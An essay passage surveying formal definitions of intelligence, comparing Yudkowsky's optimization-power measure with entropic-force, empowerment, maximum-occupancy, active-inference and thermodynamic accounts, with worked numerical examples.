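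Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Doubling them all or adding 5 to each leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so it shouldn't change the score. One candidate measure avoided this problem by measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. But then anyone could push the score towards zero by adding an imaginary catastrophe to the list of outcomes, even one with no chance of happening, because nearly all the credit would go to avoiding it.

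Later in 2023 the same researchers listed six formal conditions for a good measure. The score should vary continuously with the probabilities and utilities. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, shouldn't change the score. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero, and an action with higher expected utility should score higher. Finally, if an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score should be the average of theirs.

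They proved that a measure can meet all six conditions only if it equals the gain in expected utility over the default, on some chosen scale. Such a measure adds little to expected utility, so it fails their informal seventh condition, that the measure be interesting. They treated this as only moderately strong evidence against finding a better measure, because an unusual scale might still prove useful.

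Yudkowsky's measure meets three of the six conditions. Changes of scale don't affect it and it averages properly, but it can jump when two outcomes swap places in the ranking. It also never goes below zero, so a planner that picked at random from the 1,024 routes would average about 1.4 bits. And it can give the worse of two gambles a higher score. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle one for certain scores about 0.58 bits, while an even chance of the best or the worst scores about 0.79, although its expected value is 2 rather than 3.

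Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, suggested dropping the averaging condition. His measure, which meets the other five conditions, is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have produced a result at least as good. All of these proposals take the agent's preferences as given, so they repair the scale but don't help determine what the agent prefers.

### From optimization power to intelligence

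A powerful system need not be an intelligent one. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two requirements.

"Efficient" means achieving a lot with few resources. Natural selection has great optimization power, since it produced the butterfly, which no engineer can build. But Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards because it needed so much time and material. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he argues that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products far better than anything in biology. His first suggestion was to divide optimization power by the resources used. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined intelligence as this ratio in an article on the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

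"Cross-domain" means that the system can succeed at many kinds of task. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. This range also helps in a contest. Kasparov could easily have beaten Deep Blue by knocking the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have predicted or prevented this because its domain contained only chess positions. Yudkowsky wanted a definition that gives credit for such shortcuts, including taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand, which may be the creative solution outside a tournament.

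Legg and Hutter also require success in many environments, and *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, calls their idea "optimization power." But Yudkowsky's version is less exact on this point, since he doesn't specify which domains count or how much weight each should have. By 2025 he was describing intelligence in terms of prediction as well as steering.

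#### Dividing by resources

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense. He thought economists' production functions would come much closer to reality. These describe how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs.

Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". He gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed. If each random guess took one operation, a trillion guesses would reach about 40 bits, so the first mind does no better than chance. Two trillion guesses would reach only about 41 bits. Reaching 80 bits would take about 10^24 guesses, more than 500 billion times the number of operations the second mind used.

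Yudkowsky settled for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs of minds then can't be ranked, for example if one needs more memory and the other more time. Market prices could put memory and time on one scale, but Yudkowsky pointed out that someone has to set the prices, and a society with stupid hedge funds will get bad prices. Prices also can't help in judging how intelligent the whole economy is.

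He still thought production functions posed a harder problem. If a mind trades two units of processing power for one unit of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is twice as valuable or the mind is wasting its processors. The partial ordering is modest, but it is enough to rank engineers as more intelligent than evolution.

### Luck, effort and difficulty

Several readers complained that optimization power leaves out trials, time and cost. One commenter on *Optimization* observed that if these don't count, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which nobody would call intelligent because it just tries every possibility and keeps the best result.

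One way to avoid counting exhaustive search as intelligent is to divide a system's score by the resources it uses. Another is to score only what the system actually achieves, since in most real situations exhaustive search achieves nothing before time runs out. This second approach works if we score a whole system in its circumstances, including its hardware and deadline. An algorithm on its own has no score, because it would get one result after ten minutes and another after ten years.

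Legg raised a different problem in the comments. A tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. A reader suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing them. Legg replied that anyone could do this by sorting the points from best to worst, but doing so would already solve the search problem.

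A commenter called Toby gave an extreme case in which one program has to output 10 million identical bits and another has to output 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song in MP3 format. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings satisfy the second, so success scores less. Yet the second task is much harder than the first, which can be done in a few lines of code.

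Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it. It would be the harder of the two for someone who had to guess at random and learned only whether each guess was right. He wanted to treat the difficulty of finding an algorithm that searches the space well as a separate question. His answer is consistent, but the number of bits only compares the result with random guessing, and real problems rarely have to be solved that way. A high score on one task is therefore weak evidence of competence unless we also know how much structure the task had.

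Yudkowsky used the same distinction to explain why people underrate machines. People tend to compare a solution with the one they find obvious rather than with random noise, so an AI that does worse than the obvious solution seems to have no intelligence.

### Wealth and power

Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve things that were unlikely beforehand. For example, a billionaire who wants a palace can get one, even though very few arrangements of stone are palaces. A commenter replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone benefits from the intelligence of the engineers who designed it.

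Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in one domain. Optimization power is the ability to shape the world, and intelligence is the ability to do so with limited resources. Someone who loses their limbs becomes less powerful, but if they can still shape the world as they wish, they must be very intelligent.

This works well for money and computing time, which people can count, but less well when the boundary between the agent and its resources is unclear. One reader imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to get itself out. They run the same software but differ greatly in their ability to affect the future. We can treat the energy as a resource and call the computers equally intelligent, or treat it as part of the system and call the one with energy nearby more powerful.

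The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate than from brilliant scheming. A US president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, not because the president is the best optimizer on Earth. Legitimacy is hard to fit into Yudkowsky's ratio, because a president doesn't use it up the way a computer uses up electricity.

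In forecasting what an AI might do, its power to steer outcomes may matter more than whether it is really intelligent. If a machine wiped out humanity, the harm would be the same either way. Yudkowsky thought that a discussion of AI's global harms and benefits needed only the notion of a powerful optimization process.

### The attribution problem

Every calculation so far has used a ranking that somebody supplied. An observer who comes across an unfamiliar system has to infer its ranking, and anything does perfectly on some ranking.

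A rock in a field counts as a perfect optimizer if we rank all the places where it could lie and put its actual place at the top. It has then achieved the best of a huge number of outcomes, and the more finely we divide the field, the higher it scores. Hanson raised the general problem in the comments on *Optimization*, where he wrote that we can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference unless we start with a narrow enough range of plausible preferences. He added that this causes little trouble in practice.

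#### Goals that shorten the description

Yudkowsky replied that we may ascribe a goal to a system only if doing so shortens our description of what happens. This is a version of Occam's razor known as minimum message length. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. Reporting the sequence takes 30 bits. We could instead report that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and got it, but this description is longer, because it needs the same 30 bits to specify the sequence and more to describe the mind.

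Suppose a driver makes ten trips from different parts of a city with 1,024 possible destinations, and every trip ends at the airport. Listing the destinations one by one takes 100 bits, while naming the airport once takes 10. If explaining that the driver has a goal and is good at reaching it takes fewer than 90 more bits, the description that uses the goal is shorter than the list.

*Measuring Optimization Power* adds the condition that no description without goals works better. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" is enough. Describing a system by its goals is useful when we can predict the outcome but not the steps. For example, someone playing Deep Blue can expect to lose without being able to predict its next move. Billiard balls are different because we can only predict where they will end up by following every collision.

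The rock fails this test. If someone kicks it across the field, it stays where it lands, so a ranking that puts its old place at the top gives a false prediction. The description "it stays where it lands" is shorter than "it prefers to be wherever it is" and predicts the same thing.

#### What observers can and cannot infer

An observer who doesn't know a system's preferences can use part of the evidence to infer them and part to estimate how powerful the system is, then check whether the two together predict the rest of the evidence. Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with superconducting cables. The cables would be strong evidence of a designer even if nobody knew what the electricity was for, because transmitting electricity efficiently is useful for many goals.

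The same fact makes it hard for an observer to distinguish a system's final goals from its instrumental ones, a difficulty one commenter pointed out. If a chess program keeps its pieces mobile, an ordinary game compresses equally well whether the observer takes the final goal to be mobility or winning. The observer has to wait for a position where the two goals favor different moves, as in the queen sacrifice.

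A high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer either. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. As a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* noted, a result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 attempts. We have to compare how likely the result is with and without an optimizer.

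The test also depends on who is applying it. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people by modelling their brains as mechanisms, without mentioning their goals. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that to an observer who knew everything, nothing would ever be an optimizer. Another replied that the measure is how surprising a result would be if no optimizer were present, and that knowing there is one doesn't change this. That reply answers the objection to the measure, but Yudkowsky's rule for when to ascribe a goal still depends on what the observer knows.

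### Later repairs

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, proposed a measure that depends less on the observer. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she scores a policy, which is a complete rule for choosing actions, by how hard it is to match relative to how simple its goal is:

g(π) = the largest value, over all U and M, of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

Here U is a utility function and M is a reference machine, which fixes the agent's initial beliefs about its environment. K is again the length of the shortest program. The minimum runs over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π, given U and those beliefs.

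Suppose the shortest program for a certain chess player is 10,000 bits long. Describing the goal of winning at chess, along with suitable beliefs, might take only 500 bits. If every policy that wins as often needs at least 8,000 bits, the player scores at least 7,500, the difference between the two. We could also invent a utility function that rewards exactly the moves this player makes. No policy with a much shorter program would do as well by that function, but describing it would also take about 10,000 bits, so the difference would be close to zero. The rock scores almost nothing, because a policy can't score much more than the length of its own program, and the program for doing nothing is very short.

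The choice of machine for measuring program length also matters less than in universal intelligence, because changing the machine only adds or subtracts a limited amount.

However, a very capable optimizer can have a short program. A commenter described one that approximates AIXI by brute force, using an enormous amount of computing time. Because its program is short, its score is low, however well it pursues its goal. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said she expected this version of the measure to be only a toy model. A realistic version would also have to count the computing time a policy needs.

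Kosoy hoped to recover an agent's goal from the same calculation. A rock has no canonical utility function, but she expected the inferred function to become stable for highly goal-directed policies. Her first conjecture to this effect was false, because we can change the utility of whatever would follow an action the agent never takes without making its behaviour suboptimal. A Go program, for example, would probably play the same way if some bizarre position were worth −1.01 instead of −1. A weaker conjecture may be true, but even perfect play doesn't fully determine the goal.

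Another approach is to change something in the system's environment and see whether its behaviour adapts. *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023) describes a Mr Jones who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If someone replaced his grass with a type that needs less water, he would water it less. He adapts to a change in how watering affects the grass, which suggests that he waters for the sake of the grass. A rock would not adapt to such changes. This test gives stronger evidence than watching alone, but the experimenter must be able to alter the relevant part of the world. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, proposes another formal measure, which can test a system against one known utility function or a whole class of them.

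### Reading the goal off the system

Legg and Hutter set the goal from outside the system, whereas Yudkowsky infers it from the system's behavior. As a result, Bostrom's grain-counting machine could score very high on Yudkowsky's measure, even though its universal intelligence is 0 on a symmetric reference machine. Someone applying Yudkowsky's measure could watch the grain counter build better and better sieves, infer that it ranks outcomes by the number of grains counted, and work out how few outcomes would have ranked as high.

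Bits also give Yudkowsky a common unit for comparing minds with different goals, which expected utility lacks. But as the scenic-route program showed, how fair the comparison is depends on the baseline.

Inferring the goal from the system also requires the system to have one. If a process prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no ranking to score it by, and Yudkowsky says we can't interpret its trips around the cycle as optimization. In 2008, a reader raised the more practical case of a machine that works out a user's goals and recommends a nearly optimal plan, but doesn't steer the future towards any target of its own. The reader would call it intelligent. An examiner who sets the goal from outside can test such a machine by asking it for plans.

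## Intelligence as a drive

A drive-based definition specifies one quantity that every intelligent system acts to increase, so it doesn't need an examiner to set the goal or an observer to infer it.

Supporters of the drive view argue that a programmer who relies on reward has to write a new reward for every task, and that this method doesn't explain why a child stacks blocks when nobody is watching. If a single drive could produce exploration, tool use and cooperation, it would explain where particular goals come from. Wissner-Gross and Freer add an argument from survival. An agent that keeps many futures within reach should cope well with changes it did not foresee, which could give it an advantage over its rivals. They compare such agents, which compete for future histories, to living things that compete for material resources.

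### From entropy to a force

A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because of entropy, which measures how many detailed arrangements fit what an observer can see. Each long molecule in the band can be crumpled in far more ways than it can be straight, so random jostling tends to crumple it and draw its ends together. Physicists call this pull an entropic force and write it as F = T∇S, where T is the temperature, S is the entropy, and the gradient ∇S gives the direction and rate of the steepest increase in entropy.

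Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced arrangements at one moment with paths through time. They take the system's present state X, consider every path it might follow until a time horizon τ, and define the causal path entropy:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X), where the integral runs over all paths of length τ that start at X.

Pr(path | X) is the probability of a path given the starting state, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which puts the result in physical units. The entropy is high when many paths are about equally likely. The causal entropic force is then:

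F(X, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

The constant T_c, which they call the causal path temperature, sets the strength of the force. It and τ are the only free parameters.

For example, suppose a bead in a corridor of five cells moves left or right at random at each step, except in an end cell, where it can only move inward. Over two steps, the entropy of its possible paths is 1 bit from an end cell, 1.5 bits from the cell next to it and 2 bits from the middle. The force therefore pushes the bead towards the middle.

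To simulate moving objects, Wissner-Gross and Freer assumed that a heat bath at temperature T_r gives each object a random kick at short, regular intervals. The probability of a path is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, and a small shift in the starting position affects only the first of these. The first step follows a bell curve, so its rate of change is proportional to the first kick, f(0), multiplied by the probability itself. Putting this into the gradient gives the force on one coordinate:

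F = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f(0) Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

In effect, the formula averages the possible first kicks and gives more weight to those that lead to more varied futures. It counts variety in the whole system, including objects the force does not act on.

The force disappears if every position is equivalent, if the horizon shrinks to zero, or if the system and its surroundings are deterministic. In the deterministic case, each starting state leads to only one future, because the variety in this formula comes from random kicks, not from the agent's choices.

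### Four simulations

In the simplest simulation, a particle moves around a two-dimensional box. The force acts along both axes and pushes the particle towards the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Random motion alone would also have brought the particle's average position to the centre, but its most likely position would have stayed where it started.

The next system is a cart with a pole hanging from it, a standard model of walking on two legs. The force acts only on the cart, yet the cart swings the pole up and balances it. From the upright position, it takes little energy to swing the pole to any other angle, so more futures are open. Spinning the pole continuously would also make many angles available, but would favour one direction of rotation and so restrict the range of possible momenta.

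Wissner-Gross and Freer based the other two simulations on puzzles that researchers give to animals such as chimpanzees and crows. In the tool puzzle, a large disc stands for the animal. A small disc sits inside a tube that is too narrow for the large one, and another small disc lies outside. The large disc knocks the loose disc into the tube, where it hits the trapped disc and frees it. The large disc can then push the freed disc around.

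The cooperation puzzle has two discs in separate compartments, each with a handle at its end of a shared string. The string runs around a bar that carries a third disc, which is out of reach. The force acts on each of the first two discs independently. These discs line up, push down on both handles together and pull the third disc to where they can move it directly. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. They also started the discs in uneven positions, so the discs had to coordinate their timing or one would lose the string.

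In all four systems, interesting behaviour appeared when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough for the task. For the pole, the force had to supply enough energy to lift it, and the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

### In what sense nobody supplied a goal

Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) quotes Wissner-Gross on Entropica, the software that ran such simulations: "It actually self-determines what its own objective is." This is right in one sense, since nobody told the cart to balance the pole or rewarded the large disc for freeing the small one, and the same formula worked in every case.

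The programmers supplied a general goal, to increase path entropy. They also chose the walls, the laws of motion, the kind of random kicks, the objects the force acts on, and the force's strength and time horizon. In the puzzles, they placed the discs so that the expected solution, freeing a trapped disc, also increases path entropy, because the freed disc adds its own movements to the total. The same force would have failed if the task had been to leave the trapped disc alone.

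The force also depends on what would happen along each path, which a simulation can calculate from the laws of motion. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could sample possible futures from a learned model of its world. Much of what people ordinarily call intelligence would then be learning the model and predicting with it, while the drive would determine what the agent uses its predictions for.

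### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Accounts of this work often conflate three claims: that the drive produces intelligent behaviour, that it is present wherever there is intelligence, and that "intelligence" means having this drive.

Wissner-Gross and Freer argue mainly that the drive can produce intelligent behaviour. They show this in a few simple systems and say only that their results suggest a "potentially general" model. Some reports went further. Hewitt (2013) writes in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* that Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that systems which show intelligence uniformly maximize entropy over their whole path. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* describes a conjecture about intelligent behaviour in general. Wissner-Gross himself came close to a definition when he told Inside Science that intelligence is a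 process that attempts to capture future histories. He also spoke of a "grand unified theory of intelligence".

These claims need different evidence. A petrol engine can move a car, but some cars don't have one, and "car" does not mean "a thing with a petrol engine". Simulations can show that the drive produces certain behaviour. Showing that all intelligent systems have the drive would require examining many of them, and one clear exception would refute the claim. The chess program that gives up its queen for a quick checkmate looks like an exception.

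If a supporter answers that the program isn't really intelligent because it lacks the drive, the general claim becomes true by definition. It is then about what the word "intelligent" means rather than what intelligent systems have in common. No simulation can support a definition in this way. Supporters of the definition have to show that it is more useful than its rivals or closer to what people mean.

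### Kappen's objection to the mathematics

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the published equation gives no force in the systems that Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. If the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, as they are in all the published examples, each step adds the same amount wherever the system is. The total is therefore the same from every starting point, so its gradient, and hence the force, is zero. This holds however short the steps are.

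The force in the corridor depends on how the walls behave. The bead had less varied futures in an end cell because it could move only inward from there. Suppose instead that a bead moving into the wall bounces off it and stays in its cell. It then has two possible outcomes at every step, so every cell has four equally likely two-step paths. The path entropy is 2 bits in every cell, so there is no force.

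Wissner-Gross and Freer specified walls that the particle bounces off. Kappen treats a path that bounces as the mirror image of the path the particle would have taken without the wall, so the wall does not reduce the variety of paths. Walls that absorbed the particle could create a force, but they would then cause all of the behaviour.

Kappen also considers continuous time. Path entropy is then infinite, so it must be measured relative to a reference process. This relative entropy does depend on the starting point and might supply the missing force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify a reference process.

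Kappen notes that the argument assumes the description of the system includes everything that affects its next step. If some of the moving parts are hidden, the path entropy no longer splits into separate steps, and a force may reappear. This might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle in the box or the balanced pole.

Kappen does not deny that the cart balanced its pole in the simulation. But if the objection is right, the published equation does not explain why. That would weaken the case that this particular drive produces intelligent behaviour, because it would no longer be clear which quantity the successful systems were increasing.

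### Invented physics

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the work in their May 2013 New Yorker article, *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*. Ball (2013) reports in *Stuck in the middle again* that one of their complaints was that the physics is made up. Real particles do not look ahead and choose directions that lead to varied futures.

Ball, a science writer, replied that physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed some invented rule, because this helps them learn which features of a phenomenon are essential. Davis thought the disagreement partly reflected their disciplines. Physicists may like a short equation that produces something resembling intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care little about brevity.

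Ball agreed with the critics about a promotional video for Entropica. The video claimed that the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to, and showed it commanding a fleet of ships. Ball wondered whether Entropica had made any real money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulation.

In another reply, *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the rule as a statement about an observer's ignorance rather than a physical force. Suppose a traveller reaches a fork where one road leads to a single village and the other leads to nine. An observer who knows nothing else may treat all ten villages as equally likely destinations, and so expect the traveller to take the second road nine times out of ten. This interpretation needs no new force, but it doesn't show that the traveller has a drive, since the traveller may have wanted to visit one particular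 village all along.

Whether real particles obey the rule hardly matters for a definition of machine intelligence, because a programmer can build a machine that does. The more serious complaint is that success in four small simulations is weak evidence that the rule would work on harder tasks.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, treating the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it through its sensors. In the notation of Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), the formula is:

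Empowerment = max over P(A) of I(A; O)

A is a sequence of actions, O is the observation at the end of it, and P(A) is a rule for choosing the actions. I(A; O) is the mutual information between A and O, which is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over all possible rules P(A).

A viewer with a working remote control can select any of a television's four channels. Someone who doesn't know which button the viewer pressed has 2 bits of uncertainty about the channel, and someone who does know has none, so the viewer's empowerment is 2 bits. If the television instead does not respond to the remote and changes channels at random, the uncertainty is still 2 bits, but knowing which button the viewer pressed does not reduce it, so the empowerment is zero.

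Path entropy would be the same for these televisions if the viewer pressed buttons at random, because the futures would be equally varied. Empowerment counts only the variety that the agent controls. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) states formally that when the agent chooses only its first action, a generalized form of empowerment becomes a controllable version of causal entropic forcing that leaves out any future variety the agent cannot influence.

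Empowerment also avoids Kappen's objection. Suppose the bead in the corridor is an agent that can move left, move right or stay put, and that stays in place if it hits a wall. In two steps it can reach five cells from the middle but only three from an end cell, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits in the middle and 1.6 bits at the end. This agent has a reason to prefer the middle even with bouncing walls and no randomness.

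An agent can have high empowerment without using it. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the formula measures only potential influence, so the agent calculates how it could affect the world without having to affect it. The viewer's empowerment is 2 bits even if they watch the same channel all evening. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to a person working alongside a robot. It likewise uses the maximum to score a situation, not to predict what the person will do. Its version lets the person respond to what happens at each step, whereas Klyubin and colleagues assumed that the agent commits to all its actions in advance. With four actions and three steps, the score can be at most 6 bits.

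Empowerment is therefore a measure, and it becomes a drive only when a designer builds an agent that moves towards situations where its empowerment is higher.

### Acting in order to keep acting

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues proposed a more recent drive, the maximum occupancy principle, in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022). An agent that follows it tries to take as many different paths of actions and states as it can over its whole future. At each step, it adds the entropy of its next action to the entropy of the state that follows, each with a chosen weight, and discounts later steps.

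Suppose we count only a mouse's actions, and each later step is worth 10 percent less than the one before. In a cage where it has two equally likely moves, the mouse gets 1 bit per step, or 10 bits in total. In a field with four such moves, it would get 2 bits per step, or 20 in total. The only way to the field is through a narrow tunnel, which takes one step and allows only one move. The mouse gets nothing for that step, and the delay reduces the field's value to 18 bits. That is still more than the cage's 10, so the mouse should leave. A dead mouse has no moves and gets zero from then on, so the mouse should also avoid cats.

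Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues treat food as a means of continuing to move, whereas psychologists often suppose that curiosity evolved because it leads to rewards such as food. They proved that path entropy is the only measure that adds up over time and has certain other intuitive properties. Their simulated agents showed behaviour that resembled dancing, hide-and-seek and a basic form of altruism.

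Kiefer argues that the principle contains a hidden survival instinct, which comes from how the modeller divides the system into actions and states. The mouse avoids the cat only because the modeller gave a dead mouse no moves. If a dead mouse had four moves, being dead would be as good as being in the field. Someone also has to choose the sign of the weights. Kiefer notes that they can be negative, in which case the same formula can produce an agent that reduces variety.

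### Active inference and preferred states

The drives described so far are all towards variety or control. Active inference starts instead from the fact that living things survive only in a narrow range of conditions. Karl Friston and colleagues developed it from the free-energy principle, which was originally an account of how perception and action work together in the brain. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) explains that this "free energy" is not thermodynamic free energy.

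An agent in this theory has a model that assigns a probability to each possible observation. It gives high probability to the observations it needs to keep having, such as those of a normal body temperature. It then acts to make these predictions come true. When comparing plans, it prefers the one with the lowest expected free energy, which Kiefer splits into two parts:

Expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information gain

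The surprise of an observation o is −log P(o), where P(o) is its probability under the model, so less likely observations are more surprising. Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the world, which gives it a reason to explore.

Suppose a lizard's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. The lizard can go to a familiar rock that is certainly warm, or to an unknown rock that is equally likely to be warm or cold. Each rock's score is its expected surprise minus the information the lizard expects to gain, and lower is better. The familiar rock has about 0.15 bits of surprise and offers no information, so it scores about 0.15. The unknown rock has an expected surprise of about 1.74 bits, but finding out whether it is warm provides 1 bit of information, so it scores about 0.74. The lizard chooses the familiar rock.

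If the model instead gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the familiar rock would score about 0.74 and the unknown one about 0.03, so the lizard would explore. The formula is the same in both cases, and only the preferences differ.

The main difficulty with treating active inference as a definition that does without goals is that someone or something has to supply the preferred states. Kiefer, who defends the approach, accepts that in computer models these states work much like a reward function a designer writes for the task. A designer could even give the grain-counting machine a model in which it expects to see ever more counted grains, which would make it an active inference agent with Bostrom's silly goal.

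Kiefer replies that a separate list of preferences is "not a deep feature" of the theory. The agent can use its predictive model for its preferences too, after averaging over its possible actions. It then acts to bring about what it already expects of its life in general. This is a reasonable answer for an organism, since evolution has shaped what it expects. But a lizard and a fish that follow the same equation still need different expectations, so the model must still contain what the separate list specified.

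The information term alone gives a drive that needs no preferred states. If the agent has no preferences among observations, minimizing expected free energy means learning as much as possible. Kiefer also cites an earlier argument that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all plans are equally risky. But a lizard with only the drive to learn would have no reason to keep warm, and the theory was meant to explain how living things stay within the conditions they need.

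### Intelligence and values in evolution

Heylighen argues from biology that intelligence and values cannot be separated, at least in anything that has evolved. Like a flame or a river, an organism needs a constant flow of energy and material. But unlike a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it runs dry, a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. In organisms, evolution has turned an outside force into an internal drive to keep the flow going.

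Natural selection alone would correct behavior slowly and only through deaths, so organisms have internal substitutes for it, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Later selectors give more warning, so an animal that sees a thorn bush can avoid it before it feels any pain. Heylighen emphasizes that these selectors do not add up to a single score. They respond to different things and often conflict, which keeps any one of them from pushing the animal to an extreme.

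On this account, values also determine what an animal notices. Its eyesight picks out dangers and opportunities rather than recording everything neutrally. This spares the animal the impossibly long search that Heylighen expects an intelligence without values to face. Even in chess, 60 turns with about 30 possible moves each allow about 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

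The argument gives a good reason to think that an intelligent system needs some way of deciding what is relevant, but it doesn't show that the standard has to be survival. Chess programs, for example, have long played well by searching only a tiny fraction of the possible move sequences and judging positions by whether they help to win.

Heylighen's own view of AI also limits his argument about intelligence in general. He describes language models as remarkably intelligent, yet holds that they have no drive to maintain themselves and that they take their goals from users. If he is right, self-maintenance explains how intelligence arose in animals, but something can be intelligent without it, so it cannot be what "intelligence" means.

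### The drives pull in different directions

Even if intelligence were a drive, supporters of this view would have to agree on which drive it is. The table gives scores for three televisions, each with four channels, on the quantities behind three of the proposals. The viewer's model assigns a probability of 0.97 to seeing the news and 0.01 to each of the other channels. The variety score assumes that the viewer presses buttons at random, and the surprise score assumes that the viewer presses the best button.

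| Television | Variety of futures | Empowerment | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remote works | 2 bits | 2 bits | about 0.04 bits |
| The channel changes at random | 2 bits | 0 bits | about 5 bits |
| The set is stuck on the news | 0 bits | 0 bits | about 0.04 bits |

An agent that values variety has no reason to prefer the working television to the random one. An agent that values empowerment prefers the working television to the other two. An agent that wants to avoid surprise and has nothing to learn is equally satisfied with the working television and the one stuck on the news. If "intelligence" meant having any one of these drives, a very able agent with a different drive could count as unintelligent.

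Kiefer tries to reconcile these accounts by treating them all as ways of maximizing entropy under constraints. Active inference, for example, keeps an agent's beliefs as open as they can be while still fitting its model. Kiefer acknowledges an apparent conflict between empowerment, which favours varied observations, and active inference, which favours unsurprising ones. The common form may be useful to mathematicians, but an agent's behaviour depends on the constraints. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) treats the question empirically, comparing three frameworks by how rich and far-ranging their agents' behaviour is and by whether goal-directed action emerges without being encoded.

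### A physical theory without a drive

Wissner-Gross hoped to show that intelligence is a thermodynamic process. One can accept that much without accepting a drive. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a kind of physical efficiency:

χ = W / I

W is the work the agent causes in its environment, and I is the amount of information it processes irreversibly, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Processing is irreversible when it merges previously distinct states, as when clearing a computer's memory cell leaves no record of whether it held a 0 or a 1. The physical minimum energy for this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit at room temperature.

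Fagan finds W by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had been passive, so an agent gets no credit for watching a landslide that was already under way. But an agent that starts a landslide with a small push could get a lot of credit, even if the landslide serves no purpose. Fagan therefore adds a second version, which counts only work that serves a specified goal. If two robots each do 600 joules of useful work stacking bricks, the one that irreversibly processes 200 nats scores 3 joules per nat, and the one that irreversibly processes 300 scores 2.

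This resembles Yudkowsky's idea of dividing optimization power by the resources used, and it raises the same question of where the agent ends and its resources begin. Fagan answers it by searching for the smallest boundary that makes the system most efficient. This is more definite than letting the observer choose, but it may be very hard to do for a real machine.

The goals in the second version come from outside the agent. Fagan's definition does not depend on how the agent makes decisions, and it has no term for the agent's future options or survival. If a bricklaying robot wore itself out but did more of the specified work per nat than one that preserved itself, it would score higher.

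## How competence and drive are related

A chess program playing to win often moves like one built only to keep its pieces mobile, because averaging competence over many possible goals gives something close to a drive to keep options open. An example with two rooms shows how closely this average competence matches the drive and where they differ.

An agent can enter room A, which leads to one outcome, or room B, which lets it choose among three others. It can't go back. We don't know what the agent wants, so we give each of the four outcomes an independent random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each set of four values is one possible goal.

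Averaged over all these goals, A's outcome is worth 1/2. An agent in B takes the best of its three outcomes. The chance that all three are worth less than some number x is x³, so the best one is worth 3/4 on average. For n outcomes, the average is n/(n + 1). Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is in B for three quarters of goals.

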